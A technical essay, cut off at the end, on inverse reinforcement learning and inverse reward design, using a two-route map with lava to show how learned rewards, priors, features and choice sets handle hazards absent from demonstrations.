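In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) drop the requirement that every policy visits every state, so their framework suits environments with lava. They assume that the reward is linear in a known list of features, that its weights have a known maximum size, and that the expert errs at a known rate.

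Villin and colleagues define the identifiable subspace using the optimal value V*(θ), the highest score an agent can achieve in a given MDP with the weights θ. The score includes a bonus for randomness, which produces the same kind of noisy expert as before. The slope of V* along the grass weight is the expected number of grass cells the optimal policy crosses, and the curvature of V* is how fast that number changes as the weight changes. If V* has no curvature in some direction, changing the reward in that direction has no effect on behaviour. The identifiable subspace is the image of the matrix of second derivatives of V*, which consists of all directions at right angles to those with no curvature.

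When moves have certain outcomes and the start is fixed, the curvature in a direction v has a simple form:

curvature along v = η × variance of v · φ(ξ) over the routes

Here φ(ξ) is the list of feature counts on route ξ, and η is now how consistently the expert prefers better routes. The variance is zero only if v adds the same amount to every route, which is the rule Alice's engineer applied by hand.

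On the training map, with η = 1 and dirt fixed at −1, the curvature for grass is 4 if the agent picks each route with equal probability, and about 0.04 if it drives as Alice does. The curvature for lava is zero in both cases. Villin and colleagues prove in general that the set of directions with no curvature does not depend on the weights, because the noisy expert gives every available route a nonzero probability. An engineer can therefore find the identifiable subspace from a robot that chooses its actions at random, before collecting any demonstrations.

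The amount of curvature does depend on the weights, and it indicates how many demonstrations the learner needs. With a curvature of 0.04 per trip, the learner could estimate Alice's grass weight from ten thousand trips with a standard error of about 0.05. Near-zero curvature leaves a weight undetermined in practice, much as a tiny β did in the two-state example. Reporting the curvatures is therefore better than counting how many exceed zero.

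If moves have uncertain outcomes, the variance of the feature counts is misleading. Suppose gusts of wind sometimes push the robot onto gravel, whatever it does. The gravel count varies from run to run, but the expert can't influence it, so we can't learn from her behaviour how she values gravel. Villin and colleagues avoid this error by using how much each chosen action changes the expected later counts, which leaves out variation due to chance.

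### Running the check on the two-route map

The definition leads to a procedure that compares what the training MDP can reveal with what the test MDP requires:

1. List the features of both environments, including any terrain that only the test MDP contains.
2. Compute the identifiable subspace of the training MDP from a random policy.
3. Do the same for the test MDP.
4. From each direction in the test subspace, subtract its projection onto the training subspace. Flag whatever remains.

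With two routes on each map, the subspace has a single direction, the difference between their feature counts.

| Map | Difference in counts (dirt, grass, lava) | Direction left when dirt is fixed at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training: dirt route minus grass route | (6, −4, 0) | Grass |
| Test: detour minus shortcut | (6, 0, −2) | Lava |

Once the dirt weight is fixed, demonstrations on the training map can determine only the grass weight, but the choice on the test map depends only on the lava weight. These two directions in weight space are orthogonal, so the check flags the entire test direction as undetermined by the demonstrations.

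If the engineer leaves the dirt weight free, the angle between the two directions is only about 38 degrees, because both involve dirt. The lava weight is still as unknown as before, even though the small angle suggests considerable overlap. The angle also depends on the units of the features, so it is safer to check whether anything remains after step 4, which does not depend on them.

The check also depends on the feature list. If the robot's sensors register lava as neither dirt nor grass and the list has no entry for it, the shortcut appears to consist of only 2 dirt cells. With dirt fixed at −1, the check then flags nothing.

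A flag means that more demonstrations in the same environments will not help. Villin and colleagues prove a two-term bound for a learner that uses their algorithm to choose the environments for new demonstrations. The first term shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from directions that no training environment can reveal, and it stays the same however many demonstrations the learner collects.

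Their experiments show how much the choice of environments can matter. They gave learners 100 demonstrations in small random MDPs, then tested the recovered rewards on 1,000 unseen sets of transitions. In the worst case, a learner that used a single training environment fell 0.18 short of the best score, while one that rotated through ten environments, all about equally different from each other, fell 0.03 short. When the ten environments differed unevenly, the shortfalls were 0.24 and 0.20, so rotation helped much less.

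When a hazard is severe, the uncovered curvature in the second term of the bound can be misleadingly small, because Villin and colleagues measure it at the expert's own weights. An expert who rated lava at −100 would choose the shortcut on the test map with a probability of about e⁻¹⁹⁴, so the curvature there is practically zero, even though a robot with a lava weight of 0 would lose 194 in reward. The full version of the theorem accounts for this with a multiplier that can grow exponentially with the permitted size of the weights, but the short version omits that multiplier. Someone who computed only the uncovered curvature would conclude that lava hardly mattered. Under a random policy, the curvature for lava is 1, which reveals the hazard.

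### What the guarantees leave out

The guarantees of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and of Villin and colleagues, measure success by the reward the expert acted on. If Alice acted on a proxy that omits a hazard, a successful transfer preserves that omission.

If Alice is unaware of the hazard when she demonstrates on the map with lava, the check raises no flag, because the routes differ in how much lava they cross and her demonstrations therefore determine the lava weight. The robot then crosses the lava as she did, with no loss under her proxy reward. Adding a second unaware expert in sufficiently different conditions would only extend the guarantee to any transitions, so the robot would treat lava as harmless under all of them.

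One could try to recover the true reward by treating Alice as an expert who makes mistakes. Both papers allow for this by adding an error term that depends on how far the expert falls short of optimal. On the map with lava, Alice falls 194 short of the best true score, so the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful. On the map without lava, she falls short by almost nothing because her proxy and the true reward agree about every route, but her demonstrations there don't determine the lava weight.

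## Treating the recovered reward as evidence about the true reward

Demonstrations over dirt and grass can reveal at most the reward Alice acted on. Inverse reward design (IRD) works within that limit by changing how the agent uses the reward. An IRD agent infers which true rewards would have led a competent designer to choose this one, given the environment she was working in, whereas a literal agent optimises it as a full statement of what Alice wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed IRD for rewards that a designer writes down, so it is easiest to explain the method with a written proxy before applying it to a reward recovered by IRL.

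### The reward design problem and its inverse

In the reward design problem, a designer looks for a proxy reward that makes an agent behave well under her true reward. The inverse problem is to infer her true reward from the proxy she chose.

| Ingredient | Reward design problem | Inverse problem | On the two-route map |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | Known to the designer, if only implicitly | Unknown | Grass at −3 or −1, lava at any value |
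| Training MDP, without its reward | Known | Known | 6 cells of dirt or 4 of grass |
| Proxies to choose from | Known | Known | Grass at −3 or −1 |
| Agent model (how the agent behaves under a given proxy) | Known | Known | Takes the best-scoring route |
| Chosen proxy | Unknown | Known | Grass at −3 |

The inverse problem also needs a set of candidate true rewards, which can be richer than the set of proxies. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, for example, the learner used linear proxies to infer a true reward with hundreds of interaction terms.

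One assumption connects the two rewards: a designer is more likely to choose a proxy the more true reward it produces in the training MDP. Write w̃ for the weights of the proxy, w for the weights of a candidate true reward and M for the training MDP. Let F(w̃) be the average feature counts of the routes the agent takes in M when it optimises w̃. The likelihood is then

P(w̃ | w, M) = exp(β w · F(w̃)) / Z(w)

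and Bayes' rule gives the posterior

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ [exp(β w · F(w̃)) / Z(w)] × P(w)

where P(w) is the prior and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · F(u)) over every proxy u that the designer could have chosen. If the proxies form a continuous range, the sum becomes an integral.

The product w · F(w̃) is the true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces. The proxy's weights enter the formula only through F(w̃), so they are evidence about the true reward only through the behaviour they cause in training.

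The parameter β represents the designer's assumed reliability. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and at high β she almost always picks the best one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive this kind of formula by assuming that a person settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best, with a wider margin corresponding to a lower β. *Active Inverse Reward Design* warns that β may need tuning for each application, since a low value wastes information and a high one can lead to overfitting.

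### The posterior on the two-route map

Suppose Alice writes a reward for the training map instead of driving on it. She fixes dirt at −1 and chooses between −3 and −1 for grass. None of the papers contains the following calculation, which uses β = 1 and a robot that always takes the best-scoring route. The robot takes the dirt route if grass is −3 and the grass route if grass is −1, because the grass route then scores −4 and the dirt route scores −6.

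| True grass weight | True value if she chooses −3 (dirt route) | True value if she chooses −1 (grass route) | Probability that she chooses −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −6 | −12 | 0.9975 |
| −1 | −6 | −4 | 0.119 |

Alice chooses −3. If both true weights were equally likely beforehand, then with β at 1 the robot now gives −3 a probability of 0.89 and the other weight 0.11. It still allows that Alice may have misjudged the grass. With β at 0.1 the split would be only 0.59 to 0.41, and with β at 5 the robot would be almost certain of −3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expects the robot to sometimes take the worse route, as in maximum entropy IRL. Under that assumption, the split at β = 1 would be 0.87 to 0.13.

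Neither proxy sends the robot over lava on this map, so the lava weight affects neither the numerator nor Z(w). As in Bayesian IRL, its posterior is the same as its prior, provided that the prior treats the lava and grass weights as independent. This would be true even if Alice had written +50 for lava, because the number has no effect on what the robot does in training.

A feature with the same count under every proxy, such as the gate from the previous section, cancels too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that adding a constant to the features in the training MDP leaves the posterior unchanged.

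The robot even disregards the exact weight Alice wrote for grass, because any proxy weight below −1.5 sends it over the dirt. Weights of −3 and −50 would therefore be the same evidence. *Active Inverse Reward Design* illustrates this with an example in which Alice tunes a flight-booking agent until it picks a $7 nonstop flight. She dislikes overnight flights but forgets to penalise them, because the agent never wrongly picked one while she was watching. Her reward establishes only that the $7 flight was the best on offer that day.

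### Why the normalising constant is hard to compute

Z(w) measures how well Alice could have done with the other proxies if w were her true reward. With two proxies, computing it requires solving two easy planning problems. With fifty continuous weights, there are infinitely many proxies, and finding F for each one means solving the MDP again. Statisticians call such a posterior doubly intractable because it has its own normalising constant and its likelihood contains another that changes with w.

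The two constants require very different amounts of computation. *Active Inverse Reward Design* points out that the outer one sums over candidate true rewards and requires no extra planning. The feature counts F(u) do not depend on w, so a program can compute them once for each proxy and reuse them for every candidate.

The first approximation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose is to replace the full set of proxies with a random sample w₀, …, w_{N−1}. They found that it helped to add the candidate w itself to the sample. In print, their formula is

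Ẑ(w) = w · F(w) + Σ exp(β w · F(wᵢ))

The first term lacks the exponential and the β that the others have. This is almost certainly a misprint. On the training map, a candidate with dirt at −1 and grass at −3 makes the first term −6, while the exponentials add up to less than 0.01 for a handful of samples. The constant would be negative, and so would the probability. The version consistent with the rest of the paper is

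Ẑ(w) = exp(β w · F(w)) + Σ exp(β w · F(wᵢ))

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses a similar sampling estimate and exponentiates every term. Anyone implementing IRD from the original paper should do the same.

The two-route map also suggests why adding the candidate helps. Suppose the sample contains a single proxy, which leads to the dirt route. Without the extra term, Alice's choice has a likelihood of 1 under both true weights, because the sample contains nothing else to compare it with. The posterior stays at 0.5. The extra term adds the best behaviour for each candidate, which is the grass route if the grass weight is −1. The likelihood becomes 0.5 for −3 and 0.119 for −1, and the posterior for −3 rises to 0.81, close to the exact 0.89.

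The exchange algorithm in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (2012) also avoids computing the constant. Applied to IRD, it would propose a new true reward at each step, simulate a designer who has that reward, and record the proxy she chooses. It would then compare how well the current and proposed rewards explain the real proxy and the simulated one. The normalizing constants for both rewards cancel in that comparison. However, the simulation must draw the proxy exactly from the likelihood, and with a large set of proxies that can be as hard as computing Z(w).

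### Counting the proxy as imagined demonstrations

The second approximation of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes, which maximum entropy IRL already knows how to compute:

Z(w) = [Σ exp(w · φ(ξ))]^β

The sum runs over all routes ξ in the training MDP. With this constant, the posterior is the one that IRL would return after observing β demonstrations with average feature counts F(w̃). The agent solves the training MDP under the proxy, then runs IRL as if an expert had demonstrated the resulting behavior β times. A higher β represents more trust in the designer.

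On the two-route map with β = 1, this gives the same 0.89 as before, because each proxy corresponds to one route. The two constants can differ in other cases. A third route over 3 cells of dirt and 3 of grass would be included in the IRL sum, even though a robot that plans perfectly would not take it under any proxy, because no grass weight makes it the best route. The constants would also differ if a thousand proxies all led to the dirt route, since the original constant would have a term for each proxy and the IRL constant would have a single term for the route.

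If the proxy came from maximum entropy IRL, the approximation's imagined demonstrations have the same average feature counts as the real ones, because IRL matches the expert's average counts. If the engineer also sets β to the number of real demonstrations, she gets the posterior that Bayesian IRL would have computed from the original data with the same prior. The only information missing from the recovered reward is the number of demonstrations, which β supplies. This follows from the formulas, provided that IRL has converged without a penalty on the weights and that both steps use the same features and agent model.

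### From demonstrations to proxies to true rewards

The last result treats the demonstrations as if the true reward had guided them. Alice, however, drives according to her proxy, so there are two uncertain steps. Her driving is evidence about the proxy, and the proxy is evidence about the true reward. Writing D for the demonstrations, the chained inference is

P(w | D) = Σ P(w | w̃, M) P(w̃ | D)

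with the sum over all proxies w̃. IRL supplies the second factor and IRD the first. The formula assumes that the true reward influences the driving only through the proxy. For the result to be exact, the prior over proxies in the IRL step must also come from the designer model: a proxy is likely beforehand if likely true rewards would lead a designer to choose it.

Jeon and colleagues provide most of what is needed to treat a recovered reward as evidence, because they model demonstrations and written rewards as the same kind of choice. In both, a person chooses an option with a probability that rises exponentially with its true reward. The options are routes for a demonstration and reward functions for a proxy, with each reward function representing the behaviour it produces in training. Jeon and colleagues combine choices by multiplying their likelihoods, which is right when each choice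 is independent evidence about the true reward. It would be wrong to multiply the likelihoods of Alice's driving and a reward recovered from that driving, because the same trips would count twice.

On the two-route map, with the same two grass weights and β = 1 in both steps, the chain behaves quite differently from IRL alone:

| Trips observed, all over dirt | Probability that the proxy is −3 | Probability that the true weight is −3, chained | The same, from IRL alone |
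|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

By observing more trips, we can soon tell which proxy Alice is using, but not whether she chose it well, so the chained probability never rises above 0.89. IRL alone gives a probability of almost 1 after ten trips because it doesn't allow for the possibility that Alice misjudged her own reward.

The second step may add nothing for lava. If the engineer keeps a full IRL posterior, includes lava in the feature list and gives its weight a broad prior, neither IRL nor IRD changes that prior on a lava-free map. The chain then adds only extra uncertainty about grass.

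The second step matters much more if IRL returns a single reward with a lava weight of 0. An agent that takes this reward literally would take the shortcut on the test map, whereas the IRD posterior again includes every lava weight that the prior allows. The second step also matters if the engineer knows what Alice was acting on. Alice might say that she didn't think about lava, which would establish that her proxy's lava weight is 0. An agent that treated her proxy as the true reward would then cross the lava with complete confidence. Under IRD, the 0 is no more informative about the true lava weight than +50 would have been.

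The two steps therefore need different beliefs about lava. A designer who has never encountered lava probably has no penalty for it in her proxy, so the prior over proxies might reasonably concentrate the lava weight near 0. But the missing penalty is not evidence that she would accept a robot in lava, so the prior over true rewards should be wider.

### How the model expects designers to go wrong

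The IRD likelihood describes a designer who makes random mistakes. A mistake is less likely the more it reduces the true reward earned in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this error model is simple and assumes, among other things, that errors are independent. They leave systematic errors to later work.

Independence matters most when the engineer combines several proxies. Ratner and colleagues have designers write a separate reward for each training environment, then multiply the likelihoods. Suppose that Alice does this for five maps like the test map, each with soft ground in place of the lava. Her true reward for soft ground is −5 a cell, but she does not know that it traps robots, so she gives it 0 in every proxy. If her only alternative was a proxy with −5, then given a true weight of −5, the model assigns each omission a probability of about 0.018. Starting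 from even odds between true weights of 0 and −5, the probability of −5 falls to about 0.018 after one proxy and about two in a billion after five. It falls this far because the model treats Alice's one repeated mistake as five independent judgments that soft ground is harmless.

A similar problem arises when sources conflict. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study an agent that has two reward functions learned in different ways, for instance one from language and one from behaviour. If at least one of the learning methods rests on a wrong model of the person, every candidate true reward may look very unlikely under one source or the other. Multiplying the likelihoods then favours the least unlikely candidate. Suppose Alice's written reward sends the robot round the lava on the test map, but a colleague unaware of the danger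 drives through it in a demonstration. A lava weight of 0 gives the written reward a probability of 0.0025, and a weight of −100 gives the crossing a probability of about 1 in 10⁸⁴. The product overwhelmingly favours 0, although Alice expressly avoided the lava.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer that the agent retreat to a broader distribution. One of their criteria is that this distribution should include every reward that takes each of its weights from one source or the other, which here would keep both 0 and −100 as possible weights. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, searches for rewards that fit behaviour intermediate between what the two inputs produce. It applies the IRD assumption to each input and cannot restore a penalty missing from both unless the prior allows for one.

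IRD also assumes that the designer did well in training. Engineering practice gives this assumption some support. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors described their reward design process. In every case, they had adjusted a linear reward by trial and error until the learned driving satisfied them. Designers who work this way keep a reward because they like the behaviour it produces.

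Ratner and colleagues tested an IRD-style model on human designers in two user studies, one on grid maps and one with a robot arm. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all of them, and led to 69.8% less regret (loss relative to the best achievable true reward) in new environments. The model assumes that a designer's reward produces good behaviour in the environment it was written for. In the grid study, though, this assumption was much easier to satisfy than it would be for a designer who has to judge unfamiliar behaviour herself, because the experimenters showed participants the correct route and asked them to find weights that reproduced it.

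It can be hard to judge a robot's behaviour by watching it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which uses "IRD" to mean iterative reward design, studies systems in which language models write rewards and revise them after seeing the results. Two of its authors watched recordings of the trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks such as pressing a button, but at only 0.36 for simulated care of patients. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to see on video. With only two raters the correlations are rough, but the scratching example shows how a designer could approve a proxy whose behaviour in training is already bad. IRD, in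 this report's sense, would then treat the excessive force as something she wanted.

The third assumption is that the agent knows the training MDP. Suppose Alice writes her reward for the lava-free map, but the engineer gives the algorithm the test map by mistake. Her proxy would send the robot through the lava there, so the algorithm treats the proxy as evidence that she approves of crossing lava and that the lava weight is near 0. With the correct map, the same proxy would provide no evidence about that weight. Records of the training problem are often poor. Of the ten papers on autonomous driving that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined closely, only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

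### Which options the designer considered

The evidence in IRD comes from the options the designer passed over. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to hearing that some apples are red and concluding that not all of them are, since the speaker could have said "all". The inference fails if "all" was not in the speaker's vocabulary. Likewise, if Alice had chosen between grass weights of −3 and −2, both of which send the robot over the dirt, her choice of −3 would have been no evidence about the true weight. A robot that wrongly believed the alternative was −1 would still have updated its probability from 0.5 to 0.89.

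Freedman and colleagues use the term choice set misspecification for cases where the robot is wrong about which options the person chose from. They simulated it for demonstrations on four grid maps with lava, and measured regret against a robot that knew the person's real options. The median regret was zero for every kind of error they tried. The mean was also close to zero when the best option was in both the person's set and the robot's. It rose to 0.23 when the robot's set contained all the person's options plus a better one that she lacked. It reached 2.06 when the robot's set contained a better option but left out some of hers, although a few extreme runs among the 24 account for much of that.

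For Alice, the effect depends on whether the training map contains lava. Suppose the robot assumes she could have given lava a weight of 0 or −100, when in fact a penalty never occurred to her. On a map without lava, this error is harmless because both lava weights produce the same behaviour. Each grass weight now appears twice in the set of proxies, once with each lava weight, so every term of Z(w) doubles and the posterior stays the same.

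If the training map is the one with the shortcut, the same error makes the robot practically certain that lava is harmless. A proxy with lava at −100 would have sent the robot on the detour, so the robot believes that Alice considered the detour and rejected it. With the correct set, in which every proxy has lava at 0, all her options lead to the shortcut, so her choice is no evidence about lava and the robot's prior about it doesn't change. The chained inference can therefore cope with an unaware expert who drives through the hazard, which IRL alone cannot, but only if the engineer knows that the expert was unaware.

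Papers disagree on whether a robot should overestimate or underestimate the options a person chose from. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set, since in their simulations this made the worst kind of error less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend a small one. They prove that if a person always picks her best available option, a robot that overestimates her options can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them at worst learns nothing. In their study, ten students steered a robot arm with a joystick too crude for the tasks. A learner that compared each demonstration only with similar or simpler ones recovered the intended reward more accurately than standard Bayesian IRL. The participants were physically limited, while Alice never thought of an option, but the worst-case argument still applies. A robot that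 learns nothing about lava keeps its prior, which a risk-averse planner can use.

The engineer does not have to choose either set. Let q be the probability that Alice considered penalising lava, and suppose that true lava weights of 0 and −100 have equal prior probability. If Alice writes a lava weight of 0 for the map with the shortcut, the posterior probability of −100 is about (1 − q)/(2 − q). When q is 0.9, this probability is 9% and the average lava weight is about −9, far below the −3 at which the robot changes its route. When q is 0.99, the average is about −1, and a robot that plans by the average crosses the lava. The result depends heavily on q, which the engineer cannot get from the proxy or the demonstrations, so she would do better to ask Alice.

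## Choosing features, priors and constraints that can represent an unforeseen hazard

IRD leaves the robot uncertain about lava only because the candidate rewards give lava different weights, and the engineer has to include those candidates before inference starts. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by a likelihood, so a candidate with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the evidence. Inference also cannot recover a reward that the available features cannot express. If no remaining candidate penalises lava heavily enough to justify a detour, even the most cautious planner will drive into it.

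Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not expect inverse reward design (IRD) to perform well unless the prior covers the true reward or a reasonable approximation to it, and they list this as a limitation of the method. This coverage depends on the features that describe the terrain and the range of weights the prior allows.

A larger set of candidate rewards does not by itself identify a hazard missing from the demonstrations. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rewards as code and evolutionary search to find code that explains the expert's trajectories. Code can express a lava penalty or almost any other rule, but on a lava-free map a program with the penalty fits the trajectories no better than one without it. The more practical benefit of code is that an engineer can read it and notice that the lava penalty is missing.

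### Indicators, raw observations and classifier outputs

An indicator is a feature that equals 1 on one terrain and 0 on all others. With an indicator for lava, the lava weight is undetermined and keeps its prior, as in the earlier calculations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used indicators in their simplest experiments but considered them unrealistic, because designers would have to build a detector for terrain they had not planned for.

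In a harder version, their robot receives 50 numbers for each cell instead of a terrain type. The numbers vary randomly around an average that differs between terrains. The designer collects 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target, then fits a linear reward to the raw numbers by regression. There is no lava detector, but lava still produces unusual readings. One can split its average reading into a mixture of the known terrains and a remainder u that no such mixture can reproduce:

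reading(lava) = a × reading(dirt) + b × reading(grass) + c × reading(target) + u

A linear reward splits in the same way:

r(lava) = a × r(dirt) + b × r(grass) + c × r(target) + w · u

If readings vary little within each terrain, behaviour in training provides almost no evidence about w · u, which therefore acts as the missing lava weight. A literal agent uses whatever value the regression assigned to w · u, while an IRD agent keeps the whole range that its prior allows.

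This works only if the sensors leave room for a remainder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the features were RGB values (the amounts of red, green and blue in a cell's colour), probably no linear reward would come close to the true one. The following colours are invented, but they show how this can happen:

| Terrain | Red, green, blue | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt (brown) | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | −1 |
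| Grass (green) | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | −3 |
| Lava (red) | 1.0, 0.2, 0.2 | 2 × (−1) − (−3) = +1 |

The colour of lava is exactly twice the colour of dirt minus the colour of grass, so any reward that is linear in colour and gives dirt −1 and grass −3 must give lava +1, whatever the prior. The shortcut on the test map then scores 0 and the detour −8, and the robot has no uncertainty about lava that could make it careful. Adding a thermometer that reads 0 on dirt and grass and 1 on lava would help. The lava reward would then be +1 plus the temperature weight, which the robot cannot learn from Alice's driving, so it can remain uncertain about lava.

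Alternatively, the designer can train a classifier to sort cells into dirt, grass and target, and attach a reward to each label. Lava has to receive one of these three labels. If the label is dirt, the shortcut looks like 4 cells of dirt and scores −4. If it is grass, the shortcut scores −8 and ties with the detour, and if it is target, the lava attracts the robot. Using the classifier's probabilities instead of a single label doesn't help. They add up to 1, so the reward for lava is a weighted average of the known rewards, and with Alice's weights it can't fall below the −3 for grass. The sensor readings showed that the terrain was new, but the classifier discarded that information before the inference began.

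A cautious IRD agent may still avoid lava that the classifier labels as grass, since it is unsure how bad grass is, but it has no such protection if the label is dirt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found classifier outputs harder for every method they tried. They point out that on a map with several lava cells, the classifier has a fair chance of labelling at least one as target. The labels are also a nonlinear function of the readings, which makes it harder to infer a linear reward that explains the designer's behaviour and to estimate how uncertain that reward is.

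Two sensors can preserve information that one would lose. In another experiment, the robot's two sensors each have their own indicators for dirt, grass and target. The sensors always agree in training, but lava registers as grass on one and as target on the other. While they agree, only the sum of their two weights for a terrain affects the robot's behaviour. A total of −3 for grass could be −3 and 0, or −13 and +10, so training does not determine the reward for a cell on which the sensors disagree. This uncertainty protects the robot only if the sensors make different mistakes about the new terrain.

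An engineer could also add a fourth output for readings unlike anything in the training data. Its count would be zero on the training map, so training would leave the prior on its weight unchanged. That single weight would have to cover lava, gravel and everything else new.

### How the prior's range decides the route

Suppose the features distinguish lava, and the engineer allows three weights for it. A route's return is its total reward, and a worst-case planner chooses the route whose lowest return across those weights is highest. On the two-route map, the detour has a return of −8 whatever the lava weight.

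| Lava weights allowed | Possible returns of the shortcut | Worst return | Worst-case planner takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10, 0, +10 | −22, −2, +18 | −22 | Detour |
| −2, 0, +2 | −6, −2, +2 | −6 | Shortcut |

Both priors are centred on 0 and fit Alice's demonstrations equally well. With the narrower prior, the planner crosses the lava even though it plans for the worst case, because the lowest lava weight that prior allows still makes lava better than grass.

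A weight of −10 may not be enough on another map. If the detour were 30 cells long, it would return −30, and the planner would prefer the shortcut, whose worst return is −22. Under the true reward of −100 per lava cell, any detour shorter than 202 cells is better than the shortcut. The lower end of the prior therefore has to account for the longest detour the robot might need, as well as how bad lava seems compared with grass.

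An engineer could make the range enormous, but the robot would then go far out of its way to avoid harmless gravel. For the robot to treat lava and gravel differently, she needs knowledge that isn't in the demonstrations.

### Priors from vision-language models

Most people know that lava is dangerous without ever having steered around it. Models trained on large amounts of text and images have absorbed some of this knowledge, and several groups have used it as a prior for robots. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, apply it to a robot arm that carries one object past others, such as a cup of water past a laptop. They calculate a "viability", which is higher when the situation is safer:

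viability(d, φ) = P(distance < d | safe, φ) × P(safe | φ)

Here φ is the pair of objects and d is the distance between them. The second factor is the prior. To obtain it, Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT to list objects found in kitchens, bedrooms, offices and garages, which gave 338 categories. They then used a language model to rate about 60,000 pairs from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe), with a reason for each rating, such as spillage or electrocution.

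The first factor comes from seven short videos of a person carrying objects around other objects. Software measured the distances the person kept, and a small neural network learned to predict them from the appearance of the two objects. Bayes' rule would also require dividing by how often the objects come that close in general, safely or not. Estimating that frequency would require unsafe examples, such as spilling water on a laptop, so Chen and colleagues assume it does not depend on the objects and leave it out.

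In one test, 17 people watched videos of a cup moving to five places in each of two scenes, then ranked the videos by risk. The risk model agreed with them about the safest and the riskiest video in both scenes. ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 3 were less consistent when asked directly. ChatGPT's "thinking" version, for example, picked the shelf with the laptop as the riskiest in only one of three attempts. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since the chatbots received 2 frames from each video and the risk model received 20.

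Chen and colleagues also had 14 people rate the riskiness of a robot arm's movements in 16 situations. A planner using the risk model received the best rating 134 times out of 224. A person operating the arm remotely received it 62 times, and two learned policies, trained on about 30 careful demonstrations, received it 13 and 14 times. These are good results, but people who rate only riskiness have little reason to penalise a robot for keeping too far away.

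Chen and colleagues note that their risk values are meaningful only for comparing situations. A comparison would be enough on the two-route map, where a prior that ranks lava below grass puts lava's weight below −3, so the robot takes the detour. If the detour were 30 cells long, the weight would have to be below −14 for the robot to take it, and the ranking alone does not guarantee that.

Hazards that the model does not recognise are a larger problem. The system identifies an object by comparing its visual features with those of the 338 categories and returning the nearest match. Like the classifier with three labels, it cannot return "none of these". It might match lava to a listed category such as rug or stove, and would then give it that category's risk rating.

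A wrong match can remove the prior's protection entirely. Chen and colleagues weaken the prior with distance by replacing P(safe | φ) with

1 − exp(−0.5d) × (1 − P(safe | φ))

where d is in metres. In the robot trials, the planner kept objects far enough apart for the viability to reach 0.1. By this formula, a pair with a prior of 0 has to stay at least 21 cm apart, but a prior of 0.1 or more imposes no minimum distance by itself. Any remaining separation would have to come from the network trained on the seven videos.

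A near match may often be good enough. The trials included objects in neither the videos nor the list, such as a drone, but ratings pooled over 16 situations provide little evidence about any one object. An operator can add categories and rules at any time, but only for hazards she has thought of. Rules can also conceal a hazard. For tabletop work, Chen and colleagues gave table-like surfaces the safest rating, and a similar rule for the ground would make lava look safe.

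Other systems avoid a fixed list of objects. *Language as Cost* (2025) has a vision-language model examine the scene, name possible dangers and assign them costs on a navigation map. A segmentation model locates the dangers, and the system updates the map as the robot moves. It needs no previous experience of the hazards, which makes it the closest of these systems to Alice's problem. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) first has the model reject any task it judges could lead to irreversible harm. For other tasks, the model names pairs of objects that must not come into certain relative positions, and the robot corrects its movements to avoid them. Both systems still depend on the model noticing the hazard and describing it correctly.

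It is also hard to tell whether a model's safety score responds to the hazard at all. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested a score based on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. The score compares each image from a simulated racing car with four captions describing safety and four describing danger. The score began to fall about twenty steps before a collision, which looks like hazard detection.

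Further checks led Tetteh and Fleming to conclude that the score mainly reflects how closely the image resembles a racing car on a track, the scene that all eight captions share. The score fell by 1.37 standard deviations when hazards were far away, but by only 0.34 when they were near, which was too little to distinguish from no change. Negating the safe captions barely affected the drop, while captions about unrelated scenes reversed it.

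A score that falls when the scene becomes unfamiliar could still be a crude warning of new terrain, but the drop depended on the camera view. In the racing simulator, only the driver's view showed a clear drop before collisions, whereas in another environment only the overhead views did. The audit covers one way of scoring images and doesn't show that Chen and colleagues' ratings are wrong, but it does give a reason to test what a score responds to, as well as whether the robot crashes less. In one driving benchmark, Tetteh and Fleming replaced the model's confidence output with a constant and found no detectable difference in the rate of catastrophes.

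### Inferring constraints instead of rewards

A different approach is to learn what the expert refuses to do. A constraint forbids certain states, so no amount of reward elsewhere can compensate for entering them. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two bridges. The agent's reward favours the quickest route, which uses the lower bridge. In the real world, a lion sits on that bridge, so the expert takes the longer route over the upper one. The agent trains in a simulator that has no lion, but it can infer from the expert's willingness to give up reward that the lower bridge is forbidden, even though it doesn't know why.

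The method assumes that the engineer already knows a simple reward for the task. For a set C of forbidden states, the probability of a route is

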